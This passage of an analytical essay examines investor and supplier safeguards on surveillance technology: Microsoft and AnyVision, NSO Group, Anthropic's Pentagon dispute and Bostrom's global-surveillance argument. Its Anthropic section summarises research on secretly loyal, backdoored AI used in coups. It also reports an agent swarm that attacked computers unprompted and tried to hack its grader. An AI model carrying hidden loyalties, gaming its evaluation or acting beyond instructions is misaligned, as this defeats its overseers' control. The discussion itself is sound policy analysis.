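Microsoft tried to impose safeguards with much less power. In June 2019 its venture fund, M12, joined a $74 million funding round for AnyVision, an Israeli facial-recognition company. AnyVision pledged to follow Microsoft's principles for the technology, which cover fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. The lawful surveillance principle rules out uses that Microsoft believes would endanger democratic freedoms.

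Four months later, NBC News alleged that AnyVision's software powered a secret military project to watch Palestinians across the West Bank. According to NBC News' *Microsoft sells stake in Israeli facial recognition company*, AnyVision had won Israel's top defence prize in 2018 for preventing "hundreds of terror attacks". Microsoft hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, and his law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate.

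M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision*, published on 27 March 2020, reports that the available evidence showed AnyVision's technology had never powered the alleged mass-surveillance programme. The lawyers could not substantiate a breach of the pledge, but according to CDRinfo they confirmed that Israel used the technology at crossing points between its territory and the West Bank.

The audit was serious. The lawyers interviewed employees and outsiders and examined company records, which is more than anyone is known to have done for Novalpina's critics. But Windows Central's *Microsoft pulls out of AnyVision investment following surveillance controversy* quotes their warning that legal restrictions on sensitive information had limited the review "in certain respects". A secret military project is the kind of thing such restrictions would hide. The finding makes NBC's allegation less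 likely but doesn't disprove it.

A Palestinian who works in Israel has to pass through a checkpoint, cannot realistically refuse its camera, and has no vote in the country that operates it. The principle of notice and consent gives that person little protection, even if the software only matches faces to permits. An auditor can only apply the standard in the pledge, so an investor who wants to protect such people has to write a stricter standard.

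Microsoft sold its shares in AnyVision even though the audit had cleared the company of the main charge. It said that minority stakes "do not generally allow for the level of oversight or control" that it has over its own technology. The same limit applies to most venture investors. Microsoft also stopped making minority investments in companies that sell facial recognition, according to a Business & Human Rights Resource Centre summary. AnyVision still raised $235 million in July 2021, in a round led by SoftBank, which had also backed SenseTime.

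Microsoft had more power as a supplier. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft brought in Covington again, according to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*. In September Microsoft switched off some of the unit's services. Its supplier contract allowed this, and no minority shareholder could have done it.

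### What an owner would need

| | Novalpina at NSO | Microsoft at AnyVision |
|---|---|---|
| Control | About two-thirds of the shares and most of the board, but Israel licensed exports | Minority stake |
| Information about customers | Mostly from NSO's own managers | Outside audit, which secrecy laws limited |
| Power to end a customer's contract | Yes, through the board | None known; it could only press or sell |
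| Financial pressure | Heavy, because of NSO's debt | Negligible for a company of Microsoft's size |

Neither owner had everything it needed to enforce the safeguards it had promised. Novalpina controlled NSO Group, but it had poor information and the company was deep in debt. Microsoft could easily afford to lose its investment and learned more about the customers, but it had too few shares to tell AnyVision what to do.

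A controlling owner of a spyware company would need a source of information other than its managers. The spyware could log every number a customer targets, much as Palantir's software logs searches, and an inspector with a security clearance could read the log without asking the customer first. Suppose a police force targets 200 phones in a year, ten of them improperly. An inspector who examines 40 at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. Some improper targets would look legitimate, but an opposition party's campaign manager should stand out, and inspections would find far more improper targets than waiting for victims to complain.

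The owner would also have to be able to cut off a customer and absorb the loss. That means buying the company with little debt, or getting lenders to agree in advance that revenue lost this way will not put the company in default.

The arrangements would also have to outlast the owner, since private-equity firms usually buy companies to resell them within a few years. Part of Novalpina's system did survive, as NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2023) still describes a board committee that oversees human rights policy. But the report that NSO published in January 2026, under its American owners, dropped the figures on refused and terminated customers. It instead highlighted NSO's part in the Pall Mall Process, a diplomatic effort to curb the misuse of spyware. The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* reports that campaigners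 called this whitewashing. An inspector's right of access would be harder to drop if it were a term of every customer's licence, because the next owner would inherit the licences.

Israel's defence ministry would probably have to approve such an inspector, and NSO's customers might object. If the ministry refused, no owner of NSO could keep the promise Novalpina made in 2019. A buyer can ask the ministry whether it would approve one before paying for the company.

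## Anthropic's case for building AI while warning of tyranny

A government that uses Pegasus still needs officers to read the stolen messages and police to make the arrests. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, has warned that AI could eventually do most of this work, and that a ruler with such AI might be impossible to remove. Anthropic also builds some of the most capable AI in the world and has sold it to the US military. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites fear of tyranny as one of his main reasons for building AI.

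### How AI could replace the people a ruler depends on

A repressive government needs soldiers to shoot, police officers to make arrests and clerks to keep lists, and any of them may refuse, stall or change sides. When hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Suppose an order to fire on a crowd has to pass through twenty officers, each with a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 88%. If AI systems that always obey replace eighteen of the officers, that chance falls to 19%. Real officers influence one another, and one refusal doesn't always stop an order, but a ruler who needs fewer people is less likely to meet one who refuses.

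In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that autocracies today can be only as cruel as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be, and that AI would remove this limit. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a huge number of AI systems more capable than the best human experts, and thought it might be only one or two years away. A government that controlled one could replace soldiers and police with swarms of armed drones. AI could also read everyone's messages, persuade each person with tailored propaganda, and advise the ruler on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck".

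Surveillance needs the least new technology. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full time, and many more informers, to watch a population of about 16 million. If a language model can read a million words for ten cents and each person speaks 16,000 words a day, reading everything that 340 million Americans say would cost about $544,000 a day, or $200 million a year, roughly 2% of the FBI's budget. Recording and transcribing the speech would add to that. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record all conversations in public places without violating the Constitution.

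He also expects that AI could list people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. This would undermine Caplan's best reason for hope, that secret sceptics sometimes rise to the top of a ruling party. The list would contain many mistakes. If 1% of a party's million members are sceptics and the AI classifies 95% of each group correctly, the list would include 9,500 sceptics and 49,500 loyal members. But a ruler like Stalin, whose purges killed many loyal Communists, might accept those mistakes.

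A small group could also use AI to take power in the first place, even in an established democracy. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, name the heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest plotters. They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally, whatever the law requires.
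- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI company trains a model to behave normally until its hidden master needs it. The armed forces adopt the model without knowing. Since AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, the hidden loyalty could spread to later models.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, design weapons and break into computers until they can stage a coup.

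Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the best models, and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one independent supplier.

Part of Anthropic's remedy is to train Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The rule is in the constitution Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. Even if the training works, a plotter could use another company's model, or a government could order a developer to train one without the rule.

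### Amodei's argument for building AI anyway

Amodei has set out his argument in several essays and interviews. It has five main premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming, whatever any one company or country does.
2. The first country to build it may gain an advantage that others can't overcome, so that country must not be a dictatorship.
3. If democracies are ahead, they can spend some of their lead on making AI safe.
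4. A careful company among the leaders makes its rivals more careful.
5. Democracies can use AI against dictatorships without turning it on their own people.

Amodei writes that if one company does not build AI, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every democracy stopped, dictatorships would keep going. If so, r in the earlier formula would be close to 1. This was easier to say of Anthropic in 2021, when it was a new company competing with OpenAI and Google, than in 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the race. A leader makes the others hurry, and Amodei admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

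By his own reckoning, that could be seriously harmful. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. If competition from Anthropic has brought those capabilities forward by six months, the lost time is a quarter to a half of the extra time he wants. Nobody knows how much sooner they will arrive because of Anthropic, and the difference might be close to zero.

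Amodei fears a Chinese lead above all, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so he thinks a small lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but says Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it. A country with the best model still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers before it has a drone army. Bauschard also cites a warning that Beijing might attack Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it thought the United States was about to gain a permanent advantage.

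Bauschard's objection applies to conquest but not to repression inside China, where police can use AI that is good enough, as they already do with facial recognition, even if another country has better models. A democratic lead would therefore protect Americans from China much better than it would protect Chinese people from their own government. Amodei hopes that democracies with dominant AI could also limit what dictatorships do at home, but the only methods he gives are denying them chips and helping intelligence services weaken them from within.

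In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a policy newsletter and podcast, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, its companies could spend six months making their systems safe and still be ahead. He wants export controls on chips because they widen the lead by slowing China down, without American companies having to speed up.

But a lead also concentrates power. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) quotes Amodei's prediction that if China cannot get millions of chips, the world will be "unipolar", at least for a time. Davidson and colleagues think exclusive access to superhuman AI is one of the conditions that make a coup possible. Caplan likewise estimated a far higher risk of lasting tyranny in a world with only one country left. An American lead of a few months would probably be too short for anyone to use it to dominate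 the world, but it would also leave little time for safety work. The larger lead that Amodei wants would make both domination and safety work easier.

Amodei calls the influence of a careful company a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, some engineers join because of it, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is his account of his own company, but it has some outside support. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies for handling dangerous capabilities after Anthropic did in 2023, though they also had to satisfy governments. Amodei reports that some rivals have copied the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping to make biological weapons. These filters can take up nearly 5% of the cost of running a model, and he worries that companies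 could remove them to save money.

This premise doesn't contradict the first one, because other companies could build AI in one company's place but might not set the same example. But limits on what a government may do with AI are much harder to spread than safeguards to stop terrorists from making a virus, which almost every company and government wants. The government is a valuable customer and may want the opposite of such limits.

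Amodei warns that democracies could turn AI against their own citizens. He compares their AI to an immune system, which fights invaders but sometimes attacks the body. Democracies normally have rules to keep soldiers and spies from acting against the public, but he notes that AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around those rules, and that some democracies' safeguards are already eroding. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright, approach autonomous weapons with great caution, and pass new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. He also counts AI companies among the possible tyrants, and admits that this is awkward to say as the head of one.

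Someone who shares Thiel's suspicion of the American state has the most reason to question this fifth premise. Even if Amodei is right about China, the argument fails for that person unless someone can enforce limits on the American government. Amodei thinks democracies should arm themselves "carefully and within limits", and within weeks of writing this he was in a dispute over who could set those limits.

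### What Amodei's calls to slow down do to the argument

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", though he thought democracies could slow down slightly if they denied China chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he wrote that the industry "must slow the pace".

Amodei gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked computers without being asked to and tried to hack the system grading them. He thought a similar but more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

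His plan began with placing outside evaluators inside each AI company, with access like an employee's, as supervisors have at some banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the speed of development, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. In November he also outlined legislation that included speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. He still rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

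Both reasons Amodei gave in September concern people losing control of AI, not tyranny. The fear of tyranny now limits the slowdown, because he argues that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That lead may be shrinking. In July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones without permission, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. If the lead is six months, democracies can't take the year or two that Amodei wants without an agreement with China or a much larger lead.

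Beijing's first response was hostile. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, explains that the September essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. It is hard to ask a rival for cooperation while trying to keep it behind. The Toda Peace Institute adds that democracies weaken their claim to write global rules if they design them to shut others out. But by November Amodei could point to one small step, a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents.

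The change of mind also weakens the claim that AI is coming whatever anyone does. If companies in democracies can agree to slow down, then the speed of AI depends partly on their choices, including Anthropic's earlier choices. Amodei answers that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That is a reasonable point about technical research, but governments could have used that time to write surveillance law, which didn't require stronger models.

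Karpf objects that the company winning the AI race should not decide how fast its competitors go. If every company slows down equally, the leader stays ahead. Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Amodei's proposal for legislation partly answers this objection because outsiders would check compliance. But it would also give governments more control over AI companies, which is the first step toward tyranny in Thiel's theory.

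### Taking money from Gulf monarchies

In July 2025, Amodei told staff in a message obtained by WIRED that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar to help it stay in the lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* points out that he had previously argued that democracies must be able to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. According to The American Bazaar, Anthropic had earlier turned down Saudi money.

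His reason was the cost of competing. He estimated that the region had $100 billion or more to invest, and wrote that without that money "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier", as quoted by Benzinga. He planned to accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", so that the investors would gain no leverage over the company. He still opposed building large AI data centres in the region, which would put the technology itself within a government's reach.

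Amodei acknowledged that the investment would probably enrich "dictators", which he called "a real downside", according to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He expected accusations of hypocrisy and conceded that investors who might join future funding rounds could gain some soft power, which would make their other requests harder to refuse.

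Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round in September 2025. In February 2026, Thiel's Founders Fund and MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, helped lead a $30 billion round.

Enriching the rulers is probably the smaller harm. Suppose a Gulf fund invests $1 billion in Anthropic and the stake grows tenfold. The $9 billion gain would be well under 1% of what Abu Dhabi's state funds already manage, so it would hardly change what the government can spend on surveillance. The fund could also have made a similar profit from one of Anthropic's rivals. Whoever targeted the activist Ahmed Mansoor with Pegasus spyware in the United Arab Emirates did not need a stake in an AI company.

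Soft power is more worrying, because it grows with the company's need for money. A fund that owns 1% and has no seat on the board can't give orders, but a company that hopes for another billion next year has a reason not to offend it. Outsiders would struggle to detect this influence, since the only effect might be that the company leaves an essay unwritten or approves a data centre.

The memo also exposes a weakness in the argument from leadership. If the future of freedom depends on careful companies staying ahead, almost any compromise that keeps them ahead looks justified, and they can cite rivals' behaviour to justify the next one. Anthropic did keep one limit, at least on paper. Six months after the memo, Amodei's January 2026 essay still urged caution about putting very large data centres in countries with weak legal protections. A limit that the company set in advance and let outsiders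 verify would be more convincing than a promise to hold firm.

### Why the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk

Anthropic refused a larger compromise in February 2026. It had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes, and a partnership with Palantir that helped to bring Claude into classified systems. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". The dates up to March come from the appeals court's opinion, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises:

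| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, tells his department to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and demands that Anthropic accept such a term within three days |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude is a significant supply-chain risk |
| 6 March | The department's chief information officer orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
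| August | A federal court in California rules against a parallel designation |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds Hegseth's decision by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

The government's strongest argument is that decisions about how it uses AI belong to the elected president, Congress and the courts, and nobody elected Amodei. A company that makes missiles doesn't choose their targets, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether the supplier approves. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, supports the ruling on these grounds, writing that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. The term Hegseth wanted also covered only lawful uses, and the government could argue that mass surveillance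 of Americans is already illegal.

AI also differs from a missile in that its maker can keep changing how it behaves. A military that relies on Claude has to trust Anthropic not to change it in ways that would disrupt an operation. The same concern complicates the hope that AI will refuse a tyrant's orders, because a military can't easily accept a model that might refuse illegitimate orders without accepting that it might also refuse legitimate ones.

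Anthropic's case starts from the point that a lawful use of AI can still be unsafe. Amodei gives the example of recording every public conversation, which the law might well allow because lawmakers never expected anyone to be able to sort through the recordings. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" also agrees in advance to whatever a later government legalises. On weapons, Anthropic argued that current AI was too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person. The department could in any case have let the contract lapse and bought from someone else. Instead, it used a label designed for suppliers that might expose government systems to sabotage or spying, and applied it to contractors' use of Claude as well as its own.

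The two courts considered different laws. In August the California court found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Washington court reviewed the department's decision under a 2018 procurement security law, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority found "ample support" for the decision. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because a government may have a real reason to stop using a product and still break the law by punishing its maker for speaking out.

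In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

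The 180-day deadline for removing Claude passed in early September, three weeks before the appeals court ruled. A victory could restore Anthropic's right to compete for contracts and discourage the next secretary from using the label the same way, but it would not automatically return Claude to systems that now use something else.

### What a supplier's refusal can achieve

Refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic little in direct sales. The contract was worth at most $200 million, and in February 2026 the company's sales were running at about $14 billion a year. NSO, which was heavily in debt, could much less easily afford to lose a customer. The designation was much more dangerous to Anthropic than the lost contract, because other companies that work for the Pentagon might have dropped Claude as a precaution. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using it. A smaller company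 might have signed, and one that wants to avoid Anthropic's experience may now sign without objecting.

The refusal is good evidence that Amodei meant what he wrote about limits in January, but much weaker evidence that such limits protect the public. Israel had little power to retaliate when Microsoft switched off services to an Israeli military unit. But when the customer is the supplier's own government, it can label, investigate or exclude the supplier, and only a court can stop it.

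The Pentagon can also buy from other companies. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Critics pointed out that it also allowed all lawful uses, and within days OpenAI added more explicit wording about surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei called some of Altman's public statements "straight up lies". Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei later apologised for the tone and said he had written the memo within hours of a chaotic series of announcements. Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms.

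OpenAI therefore filled at least part of the gap, and it isn't clear whether the Pentagon ended up with fewer limits than Anthropic had wanted or with similar ones that it found easier to accept. The dispute probably made OpenAI's limits stricter. Many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines, and the added wording followed public criticism. The Race to the Top worked here roughly as Amodei describes, although it produced a contract clause that the Pentagon can renegotiate.

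The case also reveals a conflict between two sensible safeguards. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company can build a hidden loyalty into the systems that run the state. But having several suppliers also makes it harder for a company to restrain the government by refusing to help with mass surveillance, because the government can more easily replace it. If there are four suppliers and each independently has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is only 24%.

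Anthropic's surveillance clause also protected only Americans. That fits Amodei's view that democracies should use AI to spy on dictatorships, but it does not protect a journalist in Germany or Brazil. Even inside the United States, the clause covered only Anthropic's products. The laws Amodei proposed in January would bind every supplier and the government, and would outlast any one contract. But all five principles in his November outline are rules for AI companies. Without a law that limits the government, the protection Americans have beyond existing law depends on which company the Pentagon chooses and what terms that company will accept.

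## Bostrom's argument for global surveillance and Buterin's defensive alternative

Amodei would ban mass surveillance inside democracies, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has made the best-known argument that humanity may one day need more surveillance than any government has ever carried out. If a new invention let almost anyone destroy a city, he reasons, only a state that could watch everyone could stop them. Someone who fears such a disaster therefore has a reason to fund surveillance technology.

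Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, fears both disaster and tyranny. He would invest in technologies that let people protect themselves without mass surveillance.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from a huge urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

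Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have built one from a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A ban on physics research would not have kept the secret for long, and no government could have confiscated all the glass. If only one person in a million wanted to blow up a city, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 such people.

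Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot watch people closely enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a terrible crime, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

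He describes four types of vulnerability, and surveillance is the main remedy for only one:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Home-made nuclear bombs | Policing that stops plots in advance, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful states gain from acts that devastate civilisation | A nuclear first strike that the attacker would survive | Strong global governance |
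| 2b | A great many people each gain by doing slight harm | Much more severe global warming | Strong global governance, usually with little extra surveillance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden risk that its users overlook | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone with the technology exercises it |

More surveillance at home could even make a Type-2a disaster more likely. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He thinks preventive policing and global governance together would protect against most vulnerabilities. But that combination comes close to the world government that Caplan fears.

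### The freedom tag and what it would cost

To show what preventive policing might involve, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in all directions and upload encrypted video and sound. AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need them. AI and human supervisors watch the officers. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder of how else a government could use the system.

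He calculates that at $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 0.8% of world GDP after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries and 1.2% without the adjustment. He adds that the system might save money overall by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Global surveillance might also need surprisingly few staff. Suppose the software raises a false alarm about each person once every ten years, and an officer needs fifteen minutes to dismiss it. Eight billion people would generate about 2.2 million false alarms a day. Handling them would take about 69,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, fewer people than the Stasi employed to watch East Germany.

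The system would have to be extremely reliable. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, stopping 99% of them would still leave 80 cities destroyed, and stopping 99.9% would leave eight. The tags would therefore have to cover almost everyone almost all the time. Bostrom considers a biological weapon that could kill billions after a single release, and writes that it would be "unacceptable" for even one state to refuse the necessary controls, including a state whose constitution protects privacy.

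Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building such a system. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how to use it to kill millions. A government could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom warns that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk of misuse even if nobody intended it. The Nazis used the Dutch population register to persecute Jews, although the people who built it had not intended this.

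### What Bostrom endorses and what he only explores

Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He concludes that there is a *pro tanto* reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he does not judge the overall balance. Futurism overstated his argument after he presented the idea at a TED conference, reporting that he thought mass government surveillance "will be necessary".

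Bostrom also warns that better surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the result could be "game over for political progress". He hopes that a system of "structured transparency" could reduce these dangers. Several independent bodies would have to consent before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information they needed. But he admits that even if the system worked as intended, people elsewhere might build copies without the same safeguards.

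He also argues that building a surveillance system carefully in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism, because a government would then not need to build a worse one in a panic. Karp has defended Palantir in much the same way. The argument depends on the first system satisfying the demand for surveillance, and a frightened government might build the second anyway.

Bostrom is more definite about smaller steps. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, and have a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

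Bostrom's argument gives existing surveillance companies much less support than an investor might hope. It favours only the ability to stop, with extreme reliability, acts that nearly everyone condemns. Hikvision's street cameras in Xinjiang would be of little use against a lone biologist in a laboratory, and Pegasus can read a biologist's messages only after someone has decided to target that person. An investor persuaded by Bostrom should fund DNA screening long before buying shares in Hikvision or the maker of Pegasus.

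### Published criticisms

The economist Robin Hanson (2018) responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson had not seen a data series for guns, poison, germs or computer hacking that supported the claim, made by many people in the technology world, that it was becoming easier for small groups to do great damage. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who thought that one person working alone could kill no more people than one could 2,000 years ago. The researcher Anders Sandberg had also looked for a trend and found no strong one. An AK-47 and a nuclear weapon had about the same lethality per dollar.

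This is good evidence against a steady rise in danger, but Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on one. Nobody could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of explosives up to 1938. AI companies also seem to take this kind of discovery seriously, since they run filters against biological weapons.

Milan Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, worries in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. Ye Wenjie is an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who comes to despise humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, and invites aliens to invade. Ćirković suspects that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy everything. More policing might then produce more such people, which would seem to justify still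 more policing. He would rather deradicalise them.

Bostrom's own arithmetic suggests that neither effect would be large. Nobody knows how many destructive people a given black ball would require. Suppose the number required could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the number of destructive people in the world matters only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one, which has about a 6% chance of happening. Bostrom likewise estimates that halving the residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, a repressive system that doubled the residual would raise the risk only slightly, so the danger Ćirković identifies is real but probably not the main danger of surveillance.

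Ćirković also wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that nobody draws a black ball by accident. The map could help funders avoid dangerous research, but it would also be useful to terrorists.

Other critics object to the politics. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call the hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical embrace of security can lead. They ask who would define "humanity" and its interests, and fear that a powerful group would present its own interests as everyone's. Ćirković replies that they misunderstand Bostrom, whose measures become more drastic only as the threat grows. He is right about the text. But Bostrom also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be "theoretically satisfactory" if a single superpower became strong enough to impose a solution on the world. Hobson and Corry fear something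 very close to this, as does Thiel, who counts Bostrom among the Antichrist's "legionnaires".

### Comparing two catastrophes of unknown probability

A simple calculation shows why the argument is hard to settle. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Type-1 discovery devastates civilisation over the next thousand years, and that global surveillance would prevent 80% of such disasters. Surveillance would then lower the risk of devastation by 8 percentage points. Suppose it would also raise the risk of a lasting world tyranny by 4 points. The system is worth having if the two outcomes are equally bad, but if the tyranny is twice as bad, the expected harm equals the expected benefit.

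If the chance of the discovery is 1% instead of 10%, surveillance prevents only 0.8 percentage points of risk but still adds 4 points of tyranny risk, five times as much risk as it prevents. Nobody has the evidence to determine whether the chance is 1% or 10%. The risk of tyranny is no easier to estimate. Caplan's guesses run from 0.1% to 25%, depending on how many independent countries remain. If global surveillance required a single world state, it would add almost 25 points of tyranny risk and would be justified only if the discovery were more than about 31% likely.

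It is also unclear which outcome is worse. A black ball could kill everyone, or it could kill 15% of humanity and leave survivors who might be able to rebuild. A tyranny that lasted a thousand years would span some forty generations.

Hanson doubts that anyone can weigh the unlikely extreme scenarios that favour more government against those that favour less. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticise this kind of expected-value reasoning more generally. They warn of "response risk", the danger that people who study catastrophes will recommend measures that do more harm than good, and they want a much wider public to take part in such decisions. The public could then decide which risks it was willing to run, though it still would not know how likely they were.

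Bostrom's defenders can reply that refusing to estimate does not avoid the choice, because leaving the world as it is also carries a risk. They are right, but this supports building a global surveillance system only if nothing else reduces the danger. An air filter that stops a pandemic helps whether the chance of a black ball is 1% or 10%, and it would be almost useless to a future dictator.

### Defensive acceleration

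Buterin's essay *My techno-optimism* (2023) recommends technologies of that sort. According to Fortune (2023), he was responding to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wanted almost all technology to advance faster. Buterin agrees that delay is very harmful but wants to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls his approach "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes his complaint that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power".

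Buterin argues that freedom does better where defence is easier than attack. Switzerland's mountains helped small self-governing communities survive, for example, while people on open plains had to conquer or submit. Technology can change this balance much as geography does. He sorts defensive technologies into four fields:

| Field | Examples | What a repressive ruler could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Physical resilience | Local energy supplies, satellite internet | A country that outsiders find harder to defeat |
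| Biological defence | Air filters, germ-killing light, outbreak detection, faster vaccines | Little from filters, but detection can involve collecting personal data |
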